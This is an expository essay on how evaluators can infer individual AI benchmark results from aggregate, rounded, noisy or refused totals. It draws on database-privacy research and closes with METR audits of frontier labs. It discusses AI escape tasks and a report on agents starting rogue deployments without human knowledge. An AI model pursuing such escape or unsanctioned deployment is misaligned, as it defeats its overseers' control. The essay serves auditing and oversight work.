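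1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

questions. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the asker knows nothing in advance. Take any question that the asker uses. It covers the wanted item and k − 1 others at most usefully, and those others have to cancel out. Each must therefore appear in at least one more question, and each further question can include only r of them.

For groups of 20 tasks, the formula gives a minimum of two questions if groups may share up to 19 tasks, five if they may share up to five, and 20 if they may share only one. With a limit of five shared tasks, an evaluator who already knows ten of the results may need only three questions instead of five, so any individual results the developer has published are useful.

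The formula gives only a lower limit on the number of questions needed. For the four families it gives two, but the evaluator needs four questions when each covers exactly three families. When any two groups of k items share at most one item, a method from Dobkin and colleagues takes 2k − 1 questions, or 39 for groups of 20. The evaluator arranges 380 tasks in a grid of 19 rows and 20 columns and sets aside one more task, the target. Nineteen questions each cover a row, and 20 more each cover a column plus the target. The sum of the column totals exceeds the sum of the row totals by 20 times the target's result, so the evaluator divides the difference by 20 to get that result.

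That method needs 381 tasks. According to a corollary in the same paper, if there are fewer than 210 tasks, no set of such questions can isolate a result by adding and subtracting answers. With 200 tasks, the evaluator would have to rely on a lucky answer, such as a total of zero, which shows that the model failed all 20 tasks in the group.

A strict overlap limit thus protects single results far better than a size limit, but it also rules out ordinary questions. Denning and Schlörer considered it of no practical interest because most studies compare a whole with its parts. An evaluator who had asked for the total of all 200 tasks could ask almost nothing else. The limit is also weak against two evaluators who pool their answers, unless the developer applies it to their combined questions.

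Releasing medians instead of totals does not solve the developer's problem either. Dobkin and colleagues show that if all the values differ, 35 questions about the medians of 21 items are enough to reveal one item's exact value, though the asker cannot choose which item.

### Using the lowest and highest possible scores

Suppose the developer answers the first three questions about the four families but not the fourth. No single score is determined under the matrix test, because lowering A by two and raising B, C and D by one each would leave all three answers unchanged. But subtracting the first answer from the second shows that D is seven points higher than C. C can't be below zero, so the model must have managed at least seven of the ten escapes.

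Only four sets of scores fit the three answers:

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 10 |

For an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can escape more often than not, this is as good as the exact score.

Li and colleagues call this interval-based inference. In their example, sales of car models A and C totaled 200, and sales of A and B totaled 4,200. Sales can't be negative, so A's sales were at most 200 and B's were between 4,000 and 4,200. The matrix test would not detect any exposure from these answers.

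To find such a range in general, the evaluator looks for the smallest and largest values of c·x that fit both the answers and the known limits. If the results can be fractions, each search is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The search can be much harder if the results must be whole numbers.

### Yes-or-no results

Results on single tasks are often just "solved" (1) or "not solved" (0). A small example from Shmatikov has four such values and three totals: x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. Under the matrix test, none of the four is determined, but all four are once we use the fact that each must be 0 or 1. If z were 0, x and y would both be 1, and the first total would be at least 2. So z is 1, x and y are 0, and w is 1.

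These three questions always reveal all four results, because the results can form sixteen patterns and each pattern produces a different set of three totals. An evaluator may therefore need fewer questions than there are tasks, and a developer that relies on the matrix test may reveal more than it intends.

Checking this can be very hard when there are many tasks. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2003) proved in *Auditing Boolean attributes* that deciding whether a set of exact totals fixes any yes-or-no value is coNP-complete. Two patterns that fit the totals but disagree about a result are enough to show that the totals leave it open. Showing that the totals fix it requires ruling out every pattern that disagrees. No known method does this quickly in all cases, and 200 tasks have more than 10^60 possible patterns.

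Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, give a short proof that it is hard to tell whether a task's result is fixed by the totals. The proof starts from a puzzle with many overlapping groups of three tasks, where the model must have solved exactly one task in each group. Deciding whether any pattern of results fits all the groups is a well-known hard problem. The proof then adds a task that belongs to no group. If some pattern fits, the extra task could be either solved or failed. If none fits, the extra task has no possible values, which counts as fixed. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the extra task is fixed could therefore solve the puzzle. True totals always fit at least one pattern, the model's actual results, but telling whether a result is fixed stays hard even for puzzles with one solution built in.

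This result concerns the worst case, and many real lists are easier. Li and colleagues point out that practical methods exist for whole-number problems of this sort, though none is fast every time. *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000), an earlier version of Kleinberg and colleagues' paper, gives an efficient method for tasks in a fixed order when every question covers an unbroken run of them. Such questions can still reveal the result of a single task. For example, the totals for tasks 37 to 77, 37 to 56 and 58 to 77 each cover at least 20 tasks, but subtracting the second and third from the first gives the result of task 57. If the tasks form a grid, for instance by difficulty and length, and each question covers a rectangle, the problem is hard again.

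### Checking a question list before signing

An evaluator can do most of this analysis before seeing any answers, while there is still time to change the list.

1. **Write down what the audit has to find out.** Each item should be a definite quantity, such as the number of escape tasks solved or the difference between two versions of the model. Each one gives a c to test.

2. **Get the membership of every group.** The evaluator can't build the matrix from labels such as "cyber tasks", but needs to know which tasks each total covers, if only by number. A column of zeros means that no question covers the task. Identical columns mean that the questions never separate two tasks. According to a theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues that Shmatikov presents, if every task has such a partner with the opposite result, the totals reveal no single result at all.

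3. **Run the matrix test.** Software can count the independent rows of Q, a number known as its rank. The evaluator then adds c as an extra row and counts again. If the rank has not changed, the answers will determine c·x whatever they turn out to be.

4. **Look for a question that fills each gap.** When the test fails, the evaluator finds a change to the results that alters c·x but none of the answers, and proposes a question whose answer would change. With the first three questions about the four families, that change is two points down for A and one point up for each of the others. It would raise B + C + D by three points and the total of all four by one, so either question would settle the scores, and the evaluator can let the developer choose. The developer's first offer may well be stricter than its secrets require. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that finding the most information a database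 can release without exposing a record is itself an NP-complete problem, so even a willing developer may not have found the most generous safe list.

5. **Remove each question in turn and test again.** This shows which single refusal would ruin the audit. The four questions about three families each are all necessary for exact scores. If the evaluator adds the total of all four families, any one of the five questions can go unanswered. The spare question also provides a check, because the four smaller totals must add up to three times the large one.

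6. **Try out invented results.** The evaluator makes up scores for a model that is weak at everything except the most dangerous tasks, works out the totals, and calculates what range of scores would fit them. When the developer merges C and D, a true score of 9 on escapes leaves a range from 1 to 10, so the list would not reveal the danger.

7. **Require all totals to come from one saved set of results.** The tracker method assumes that the data stay the same between questions. Shieh and Lin (1999), in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases*, note that Chin's method for guarding a database also forbids updates. A language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even if the developer has changed nothing. If the developer had rerun the tests between the two questions about tasks 41 to 61, the difference between 13 and 12 would say nothing reliable about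 task 57.

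## Recovering single results from rounded, noisy or partly false totals

The matrix test requires exact totals, but a developer that wants to keep single results secret may round its totals, add random noise to them, or falsify some. An evaluator can often still recover the results if it asks enough questions and the errors are not too large.

### Stepping over a rounding boundary

If the developer in the example of the 200 security tasks rounds every total to the nearest ten, subtraction does not reveal the result for task 57. The total for tasks 41 to 61 is 13 with task 57 and 12 without it, and both round to 10.

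The evaluator can get around this by enlarging the group. The evaluator starts with the twenty tasks other than 57, adds tasks 62, 63, 64 and so on one at a time, and asks for a new total after each addition. The answer stays at 10 until the evaluator adds task 65, then rises to 20. Since 14 rounds to 10 and 15 rounds to 20, the model must have solved task 65 and exactly 14 of the tasks already in the group. The evaluator then replaces task 65 with task 57. The new answer is 20 if the model solved task 57 and 10 if it failed.

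The evaluator can test any other task outside the same group of 14 solved tasks with one question, by adding it to the group. To test a task inside the group, the evaluator swaps it for task 65. The answer stays at 10 if the model solved the removed task and rises to 20 if the model failed it. Learning all 200 results this way takes little more than 200 questions.

The method works because rounding follows a fixed rule, so a small change in the true total sometimes produces a large, unmistakable change in the answer. Random noise blurs the point where the answer changes, so the evaluator has to combine many answers.

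### How much error hides the results

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much error is needed to protect a list of n yes-or-no entries. In their setting, the asker can choose any group of entries and learn how many are "yes", with an error of at most E.

One of their two theorems concerns an asker who can ask about every possible group of tasks. If the asker picks any list of 0s and 1s that fits all the answers to within E, the list is wrong about at most 4E entries. One of the questions covered exactly the tasks that the list marks as solved but the model failed. The true total for this group is zero, while the total implied by the list is the size of the group. The released answer is within E of both totals, so the group has at most 2E tasks. By the same reasoning, there are at most 2E tasks that the model solved but the list marks as failed.

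Rounding to the nearest ten gives an E of 5, so this asker would get at least 180 of the 200 results right. But 200 tasks form far too many groups for anyone to ask about them all, so the theorem shows what unlimited questioning could achieve. Only errors that grow in proportion to the length of the list offer real protection against unlimited questioning.

Their other theorem describes an attack that a computer can carry out. If the errors are small compared with √n, about n(log n)² random questions are enough to recover nearly the whole list, and the share of wrong entries shrinks toward zero as n grows. With logarithms to base 2, that is nearly 12,000 questions for 200 tasks, though practical tests have needed far fewer. The attack has four steps:

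1. The evaluator draws random groups, in effect tossing a coin for each task to decide whether it joins.
2. The developer releases a total for each group, with some error.
3. The evaluator gives each task an unknown value between 0 and 1 and looks for values that add up, in every group, to within E of the released total. Because fractions are allowed, this is a linear program and quick to solve. A solution always exists, since the true results are one.
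4. The evaluator rounds each value to 0 or 1.

The square root appears because random differences mostly cancel. Suppose a wrong list differs from the true results on 100 of the 200 tasks, marking 50 failures as successes and 50 successes as failures. A random group contains about half of each kind, so the list's total typically differs from the true total by about 5, which is half the square root of 100. Some of the answers will contradict the wrong list if their errors are well below 5, but the list will probably fit if the errors are well above 5. For lists that are wrong about a fixed share of the tasks, the typical difference grows in proportion to √n.

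A developer whose answers may be off by up to ten can therefore reveal the model's overall score but almost nothing about single tasks. The model solved 109 of the 200 tasks, or 54.5%. If the developer answers every question with 54.5% of the group's size, it will be within ten of the truth for more than 99% of random groups. It has to adjust its answers only for the rest.

Those errors are planned. If the developer instead adds new random noise to each answer, the noise partly averages out, and an evaluator can overcome more of it by asking more questions. Doubling the noise requires about four times as many questions for the same accuracy.

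### When some of the answers are false

The attack can fail if even one answer is wildly wrong, because there may be no set of values that fits all the totals. In *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007) studied a version that tolerates false answers by choosing the values that minimize the sum of the gaps between the released totals and the totals those values imply. They proved that this recovers the list as long as fewer than about 23.9% of the answers are false, however large the false answers' errors are and wherever they are placed. The recovery is perfect if the other answers are exact. If they contain errors of up to α, the number of wrong entries is at most a constant times α², regardless of the length of the list.

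The threshold comes from the bell curve used in the proof, where each question asks for a sum of all the entries, with weights drawn at random from that curve. Replacing the true list with a wrong one would change the answers by amounts that also follow a bell curve. A liar promoting the wrong list does best to falsify the answers that would change most, and the largest 23.9% of the changes make up half of the total change. If the liar falsifies a smaller share, the true answers account for more than half of the total change, so the true list still fits the answers better than the wrong one.

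Few developers would agree to questions with such odd weights. But Dwork and colleagues also cover questions that take the total for a random group of tasks and subtract the total for all the others. If fewer than 23.9% of the answers to these questions are false and the rest are exact, at most a fixed number of the recovered entries are wrong. An evaluator who knows the overall score can calculate this difference by doubling an ordinary group total and subtracting the overall score, though this also doubles any noise in the group total.

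In the proof of this guarantee, the number of questions required per task grows roughly as 2π/(0.239 − ρ)³, where ρ is the share of false answers. If a tenth of the answers are false, each task requires more than 2,000 questions. Proofs like this one often require far more questions than the method needs in practice.

A developer that lies only occasionally gains little and risks exposure. If it falsifies 100 of 2,000 totals, the evaluator may still recover the individual results, recompute every total from them, and see which reported totals were far off.

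A developer that sees all the questions before answering can make the method return any list it likes by falsifying more than 23.9% of its answers. A developer that chooses which answers to falsify without looking at the questions has to falsify about half of them to defeat the method. Slower methods, which search through all possible lists, still work if fewer than half of the answers are false. Even if only a third of the answers are accurate, such a search narrows the possibilities to at most three lists, one of them nearly right.

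But a developer can hide that its model passed task 57 by subtracting one from every total that includes the task. About half of all random groups include it, so well over 23.9% of the answers are false, though each is off by only one. The evaluator will then conclude that the model failed task 57. No analysis of the totals can expose the lie, because an honest developer whose model had failed the task would have given the same answers.

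### An attack on a commercial system

Diffix, a product of the company Aircloak, let analysts ask unlimited questions about private databases and gave them noisy counts in response. It added a layer of noise for each condition in a question, withheld small counts, and blocked many ways of combining conditions or rewording a question to average out the noise. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

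In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) attacked a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' ID numbers and wanted to find out which loans had the status "C". The main difficulty was asking about random groups of clients, because listing the members one by one would have required many conditions and added a lot of noise. They instead defined each group with a short formula based on the ID numbers. For example, a formula might multiply each ID by a prime number, raise the product to a fractional power, and select the clients for whom a certain digit of the result was even. This made the groups random enough for the attack.

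The attack used 3,500 questions about a range of IDs that contained 73 loans. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, about half the square root of 73. A linear program that minimised the sum of the gaps correctly recovered the status of every loan. The same attack also made no errors on ranges with 110, 130 and 142 loans.

Cohen and Nissim also simulated the attack. With 100 entries and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 questions and 99% at 2,050. With 2,550 questions, accuracy fell below 99% when the standard deviation of the noise reached 5, and below 95% when it reached 7. The length of the list made little difference, and a laptop solved each linear program in under four seconds. In another simulation, the attacker didn't know the clients' IDs. Of 100 possible IDs, 12 belonged to clients, and the attack found 11 with no false positives.

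### The 2010 census and the role of chance

In the Diffix attack, the attackers chose the groups. The US Census Bureau investigated whether someone could also recover individual records from its published tables, for which the Bureau had chosen the groups. For the 2010 census, the Bureau had swapped some households between places and then published more than 150 billion statistics based on the swapped records, many for single blocks. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to work out the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of each of the 308.7 million people in the file.

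Some blocks needed no software. For example, the tables for one block in Yankton, South Dakota, show a single resident, a White, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, the team used a program that searches for whole-number solutions. Most of these problems were small because the average inhabited block had about 50 people.

The team then calculated how much two sets of records could differ and still produce the same tables. In 70% of the inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they could not differ at all if age was grouped into 38 bands. Anyone could have established this from the published tables alone. Each additional table narrowed the possibilities, and with only 32 of the 34 tables, the records of 83 million people were certain. Swapping had altered some of the recovered records, but across the whole country 91.9% agreed with the original census responses.

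Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, had objected to an earlier version of the experiment. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed people matched someone on the same block in exact age, sex, race and ethnicity, but had not checked how many matches chance would produce. In a simulation of 10,000 blocks, a randomly chosen age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. They estimated that 40.9% would match on all four traits if everyone were also assigned the block's most common race and ethnicity. They concluded that the reconstruction did not perform much better than random guessing. Blocks with fewer than ten people were an exception. On those blocks, random guesses at age and sex matched someone only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau matched just over 20% on all four traits.

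Abowd and colleagues reply that this comparison let several reconstructed people match the same real person, which inflates the match rate. Even with stricter matching, though, guessing does well on average by their own figures. When they linked their reconstructed records to commercial data on names, addresses and ages to infer each person's race and ethnicity, they were right 41.2% of the time, while guessing the most common combination on the block was right 45.9% of the time. But such a guess reveals nothing about a person's own census form, since it would be just as accurate if that person had never returned one.

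They therefore looked at people for whom guessing works poorly. In the blocks with only one possible solution, 3.4 million people were each the only one of their sex and age band in their block and differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity. With accurate outside data, the attack made a prediction for 2.4 million of them and was right 95.2% of the time. Guessing the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing each combination in proportion to its share of the block's population was right 20.2% of the time.

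The objection shows that an overall match rate is poor evidence of disclosure. It does not affect the proof that, in most blocks, only one set of records fits the tables, and the reply is convincing on that point. As for practical harm, *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of disclosure control in the census, finds no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's responses.

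Accuracy rates can also mislead an evaluator who is judging a reconstruction of individual results. If a model solved only ten of 200 dangerous tasks, a reconstruction that marks every task as failed is 95% accurate but misses all ten successes. A better measure is how many of the ten successes the reconstruction identifies and how many failures it wrongly marks as successes.

Swapping more households would not have stopped the census attack. When Abowd and colleagues simulated swapping half of all housing units, the attack was still right 77.9% of the time for the most exposed group. With the noise system that the Bureau adopted for 2020, the figure fell to 21.8%, close to the accuracy of proportional guessing.

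### A ceiling on detection

The 2020 system builds on differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. A way of releasing answers satisfies ε-differential privacy if changing one record can multiply the probability of any set of possible answers by at most e^ε. For ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so the probabilities are almost the same whether or not the model solved a particular task.

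This guarantee limits what any evaluator can detect from the answers. Let each record be the result of one task, and suppose that a dangerous model and a harmless one differ on k tasks. Turning one list of results into the other means changing k records, so the probability of any set of answers changes by a factor of at most e^(kε). The evaluator raises the alarm for some sets of answers and not for others. Whatever the rule, it follows that

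detection rate ≤ e^(kε) × false-alarm rate

With ε = 0.1 and a rule that wrongly accuses 5% of harmless models, the limits are as follows:

| Tasks on which the models differ (k) | Factor e^(kε) | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 1.65 | 8.2% |
| 10 | 2.72 | 13.6% |
| 20 | 7.39 | 36.9% |
| 50 | 148 | No limit from this formula (742%) |

At k = 50 the bound doesn't restrict the rate, since no rate can exceed 100%. Applying the same guarantee to the probability of no alarm gives a ceiling of 99.4%, which barely restricts it.

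A single noisy total can reach the limit for k = 5. Suppose the evaluator knows that a harmless model would solve 104 of the 200 tasks and the dangerous one 109. To meet ε = 0.1, the developer adds noise with an average size of ten, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak). If the evaluator raises an alarm at totals above 127, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 8.2%. If the dangerous model had solved 154 tasks instead, the same rule would detect it 96.6% of the time.

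Asking more questions does not raise the limit on detection as long as ε covers the whole audit. But if the developer promises ε = 0.1 for each answer separately, 100 answers can add up to ε = 10, and the formula no longer limits detection even for k = 5. An evaluator needs to know whether the promised ε applies to one answer or to all of them, and what counts as a record.

The evaluator can also try to increase k before testing by having the developer include more tasks that depend on the dangerous ability. An ability that affects fifty tasks may be detectable under a guarantee that would hide one affecting only five. The ceiling applies only to what the released answers reveal, so an evaluator who can also prompt the model directly may learn more.

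### The price in benchmark scores

For a benchmark of 200 tasks, the number of group scores an evaluator needs to recover single results depends heavily on how the developer protects those scores. In the table, the figures for a standard deviation of 4 come from Cohen and Nissim's simulations with 100 entries. The figures for a standard deviation of 8 are based on the assumption that twice the noise requires four times as many questions.

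| Form of the released scores | Group scores needed to recover the single results |
|---|---|
| Exact | At most 200 |
| Rounded to the nearest ten | A little over 200 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 4 | About 1,150 for 95% accuracy, 2,050 for 99% |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 8 | About 4,600 for 95% accuracy, 8,200 for 99% |
| ε = 0.1 for the whole audit | No number is enough |

When answers are noisy, learning a single result takes nearly as many questions as learning the whole list. To learn only about task 57, the evaluator could ask about many pairs of groups that differ only in that task and average the differences. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, being right 95% of the time would take about 350 pairs, or 700 questions. Random groups require fewer questions per result because each answer gives information on half of the tasks at once.

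A gatekeeper has an obvious reason to refuse a request for 2,000 random group scores, because granting it would effectively reveal the single results. The request is also easy to recognise, since ordinary research has no use for the total score on tasks whose numbers satisfy a strange formula. Aircloak responded to the attack in this way, restricting the functions that analysts could use in their questions, according to *When the signal is in the noise* (2018), which describes another attack on Diffix. A later version of Diffix, described in *Diffix Elm* (2022), doesn't let the asker specify which people a count includes.

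The gatekeeper can also limit the number of questions. Dwork and Nissim explain in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that heavy noise is needed only when the number of questions is not small compared with the number of records. A low limit also prevents full recovery from rounded scores. A score on 200 tasks, rounded to the nearest ten, has only 21 possible values, so 45 answers cannot distinguish all the possible patterns of results. They can still reveal the results of selected tasks, as the method for task 57 did with a handful of questions.

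An evaluator who has to accept the developer's choice of totals will rarely be able to reconstruct many individual results. *Anonymization*, a review of privacy methods, identifies only one successful attack of this type on real statistics that the attacker had not chosen, the Census Bureau's attack on its own tables. Those 34 tables contained about 5 billion independent statistics, or sixteen for each person. A developer that releases an overall score and ten category scores for 200 tasks provides about one number for every eighteen tasks.

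Asking for one total that covers only the dangerous tasks is usually more realistic. Suppose the benchmark has twenty escape tasks and the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 to their total. If the released total is 15, the model very probably solved at least seven of them.

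## Reading refusals, redactions and withdrawals

A developer that doesn't want to release even a rounded or noisy total can refuse the question, black out part of the evaluator's report, or leave the audit. Each step can reveal something about the hidden results, and how much depends on what the developer looked at before deciding.

### How a refusal can give away the answer

Suppose a developer has tested a model on three families of ten tasks each, and the developer's gatekeeper answers truthfully unless the answer would reveal a single family's score. The evaluator asks for the sum of the three scores and gets 15. The evaluator then asks for the highest score, and the gatekeeper refuses.

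If the highest score were below 5, the three scores would add up to less than 15. If it were above 5, several combinations would fit, no family's score would be certain, and the gatekeeper would have answered. So the highest score is 5, and all three scores must be 5. Shmatikov credits the example to Kobbi Nissim, who also worked with Irit Dinur on recovering records from noisy totals.

*Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) shows that a refusal can also reveal a score when the evaluator asks only for maximums. In our example, the model scored 4 on reverse engineering, 7 on web attacks, 2 on cryptography and 9 on escapes. The evaluator learns that the highest of the four scores is 9, then asks for the highest of the first three. If one of those had also been 9, this gatekeeper would have answered, because the answer would have left every score uncertain. A refusal therefore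 shows that the 9 belongs to escapes, as would the truthful answer, 7.

Sometimes a refusal becomes informative only later. In another of Shmatikov's examples, values run from 0 to 100, and the gatekeeper refuses any question whose answer would reveal a value to within one point. The asker first requests the sum of two values, and the gatekeeper refuses. Only an extreme sum would reveal the values that closely, so both must be very low or both very high. The asker then learns that the second and third values add up to 50. The second can't be very high, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

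An evaluator should therefore record refusals as well as answers. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) presents a gatekeeper that, as a safeguard, works out everything each refusal reveals and takes it into account when judging the next question. An evaluator who knows the gatekeeper's rule can do the same calculation and add what each refusal reveals to the list of conditions that the hidden results must satisfy.

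### Refusals that reveal nothing

In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing, the method behind simulatable refusals. The gatekeeper checks every possible set of results that fits the earlier answers, without looking at the real results, and refuses if the new answer would reveal a protected value in any of those sets. The asker could run the same check and predict the refusal.

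In the first example, a simulatable gatekeeper would refuse to give the highest score after releasing the sum of 15, whatever the three scores were. This protects the model that scored 5 on everything, but the refusal is unnecessary for 90 of the 91 ways that three whole-number scores from 0 to 10 can add up to 15. The highest score reveals the other two only when all three are 5.

A simulatable gatekeeper has to refuse even more questions when the results are yes-or-no. Any group of twenty tasks might contain twenty successes or none, and either total would reveal every result in the group. A simulatable gatekeeper that has to rule out this possibility can't release any totals. A gatekeeper that looks at the real results and refuses only totals of 0 and 20 can answer most questions, but the evaluator can then infer from a refusal that the model solved either all twenty tasks or none. If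 the evaluator also knows that the model solved only 12 of the 200 tasks, they can infer that it solved none of the twenty.

Kenthapadi and colleagues also offered a compromise, which they developed further in *Denials leak information* (2013). The gatekeeper tolerates a small chance of disclosure, which it estimates from the results that are likely given the earlier answers. If all 91 combinations are equally likely, the chance that the highest score reveals all three scores is about 1.1%. A gatekeeper that tolerates 2% would always answer, even in the one case where the answer reveals them. The method depends on an assumption about which results are likely, which a developer and an evaluator may well disagree about.

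Some simple rules are simulatable without any such calculation. One is a minimum group size, because anyone can predict which groups it excludes. Another is a rule against answering two questions whose groups differ by one task. Under that rule, the developer in the task 57 example would refuse the second question whether or not the model had solved the task, so the evaluator would learn nothing about task 57 from the refusal. But if the developer had already released both totals for two groups that differed only by task 58, the evaluator would have good reason to ask what was different about task 57.

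An evaluator can test whether a refusal is simulatable by checking whether it could have been predicted from the written rules alone, without seeing the answer.

### Refusing compared with lying

A gatekeeper could also protect a secret by lying. Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti compared refusing with lying in their work on controlled query evaluation, a logic-based approach to database security. Their gatekeeper has a list of statements that the asker must not be able to infer, and it tracks what its answers so far imply. When a truthful answer would let the asker infer a listed statement, the gatekeeper either refuses or gives the opposite answer.

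Lying requires more foresight. Suppose the list contains "the model solved task 57" and "the model solved task 112", but the model solved only task 57. The evaluator asks whether the model solved at least one of the two, and the gatekeeper truthfully answers yes, which confirms neither statement. The evaluator then asks about task 57. If the gatekeeper lies and says no, the evaluator will infer the other listed statement, that the model solved task 112. If the evaluator then asks about task 112, "yes" would confirm that statement and "no" would expose the earlier lie. To avoid this, the gatekeeper would have had to lie in answer to the first question.

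A gatekeeper that refuses can answer the first question truthfully and decline the other two. It has to decline the question about task 57 whatever the result, because a truthful "no" would point to task 112. So if the asker knows the list, a safe refusal again cannot depend on the actual result.

In *Lying versus refusal for known potential secrets* (2001), Biskup and Bonatti found that neither lying nor refusing is better in general, and that under fairly natural assumptions both give the asker exactly the same information. An asker who knows the list of potential secrets also knows that a lying gatekeeper would always say "no" to a question about a listed statement, so that "no" gives the asker no more information than a refusal. In a later method of theirs, the gatekeeper lies when the truth would reveal a secret and refuses only when "yes" and "no" both would. This lets the gatekeeper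 answer more questions truthfully.

The result weakens any argument that a developer being audited needs to lie to protect its secrets. If the agreement names the protected subjects, refusing should protect them about as well as lying would. Refusals are also much better for the evaluator, because they show what it hasn't been able to learn. But if the evaluator doesn't know which subjects the developer is protecting, it can't tell a lie from an honest answer.

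### When silence is bad news

Database researchers study how to make a refusal uninformative. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a buyer should assume the worst when a seller stays silent, provided that the seller could prove the truth at no cost.

Suppose each developer can prove how many of ten escape tasks its model solved and wants the number to look low. Every score from 0 to 10 is equally likely. If evaluators assumed that silent developers had the average score of 5, developers with scores from 0 to 4 would publish them. The silent developers would then average 7.5, so those with scores of 5, 6 and 7 would publish too. The remaining scores would average 9, so a developer with an 8 would publish, and then one with a 9. Only a developer whose model solved all ten tasks would gain nothing by publishing, so evaluators could infer that a silent developer's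 model scored 10.

This reasoning depends on the evaluator knowing that the developer has the score and could release it. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose, because a company with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

The effect is easy to calculate for the escape scores. Imagine 22 developers, two for each score, and suppose that one of each pair has an innocent reason for silence, such as never having run the test. Those 11 stay silent, and their models' scores add up to 55. Of the other 11, the five with scores from 6 to 10 also stay silent, and their scores add up to 40. The 16 silent developers average 95/16, or about 5.9. A developer with a score of 5 does better by publishing, and one with a 6 does better by staying silent, so nobody has a reason to change course. The same calculation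 for other shares of innocent reasons gives the following results:

| Chance of an innocent reason | Scores that developers choose to withhold | Average score behind silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 8 to 10 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 6 to 10 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 6 to 10 | 5.1 |

Even a 10% chance of an innocent reason for silence protects developers whose models solved eight or more of the ten tasks. At 50%, silence raises the evaluator's estimate by less than one task. An evaluator who wants to learn more from silence should try to rule out innocent reasons, for example by having the developer confirm in writing, before the audit, which tests it has run.

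Dye's innocent reason was a lack of information, but the same arithmetic applies to a trade secret or a legal ban, as long as the reason is equally likely at every score. Some legitimate reasons, however, depend on the score. A developer that withholds a transcript because it describes a working attack has confirmed that the model produced one, so the refusal is evidence of the capability even though it is justified.

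The argument also works only if the evaluator knows which answer the developer wants people to believe. This is fairly clear for escape tasks but harder to determine for a company's speed of progress, because the company may want investors to think it is fast and regulators to think it is slow.

### Companies that could leave without a trace

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, mainly examined whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public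 facts METR could publish.

A company could leave the exercise before approving the release of any such facts, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part. It could therefore read METR's private findings and then withdraw. Grossman and Milgrom's argument doesn't apply to such a company, because outsiders don't know it took part and so can't interpret its silence. The report names four participants, but it would not name any company that had withdrawn.

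METR's finding that agents could start small rogue deployments would hold however many companies withdrew, because evidence from the companies that stayed is enough to support it. Its finding that agents could not make such deployments highly robust is less secure, because a company whose agents could do so would have had the strongest reason to withdraw.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that a number of interesting supporting details were removed without a note. A reader who finds no note can't tell whether a company removed nothing or removed something that METR considered minor.

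METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both its decision to offer a silent exit and its choice of which redactions to contest. In return, METR could publish its report without the companies' approval, which earlier agreements had required for certain reports. These terms seem reasonable for a pilot, but they would be a poor model for audits that the public is supposed to rely on.

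### An assessment with most of the key evidence missing

METR had different terms for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

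METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) also lists detailed estimates of how much AI had contributed to developing the models as missing.

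*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a public defence of the redactions by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He also gave Anthropic's stated reason, that the evidence could speed up other AI developers. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

A company would want to keep its training methods from competitors whether or not its progress had doubled, so Dye's objection applies fully, and it would be a mistake to read the redactions as an admission of something worse. METR had also read the redacted material and took it into account in its published conclusions. This is the main difference from an ordinary refusal, where the evaluator knows no more than the public.

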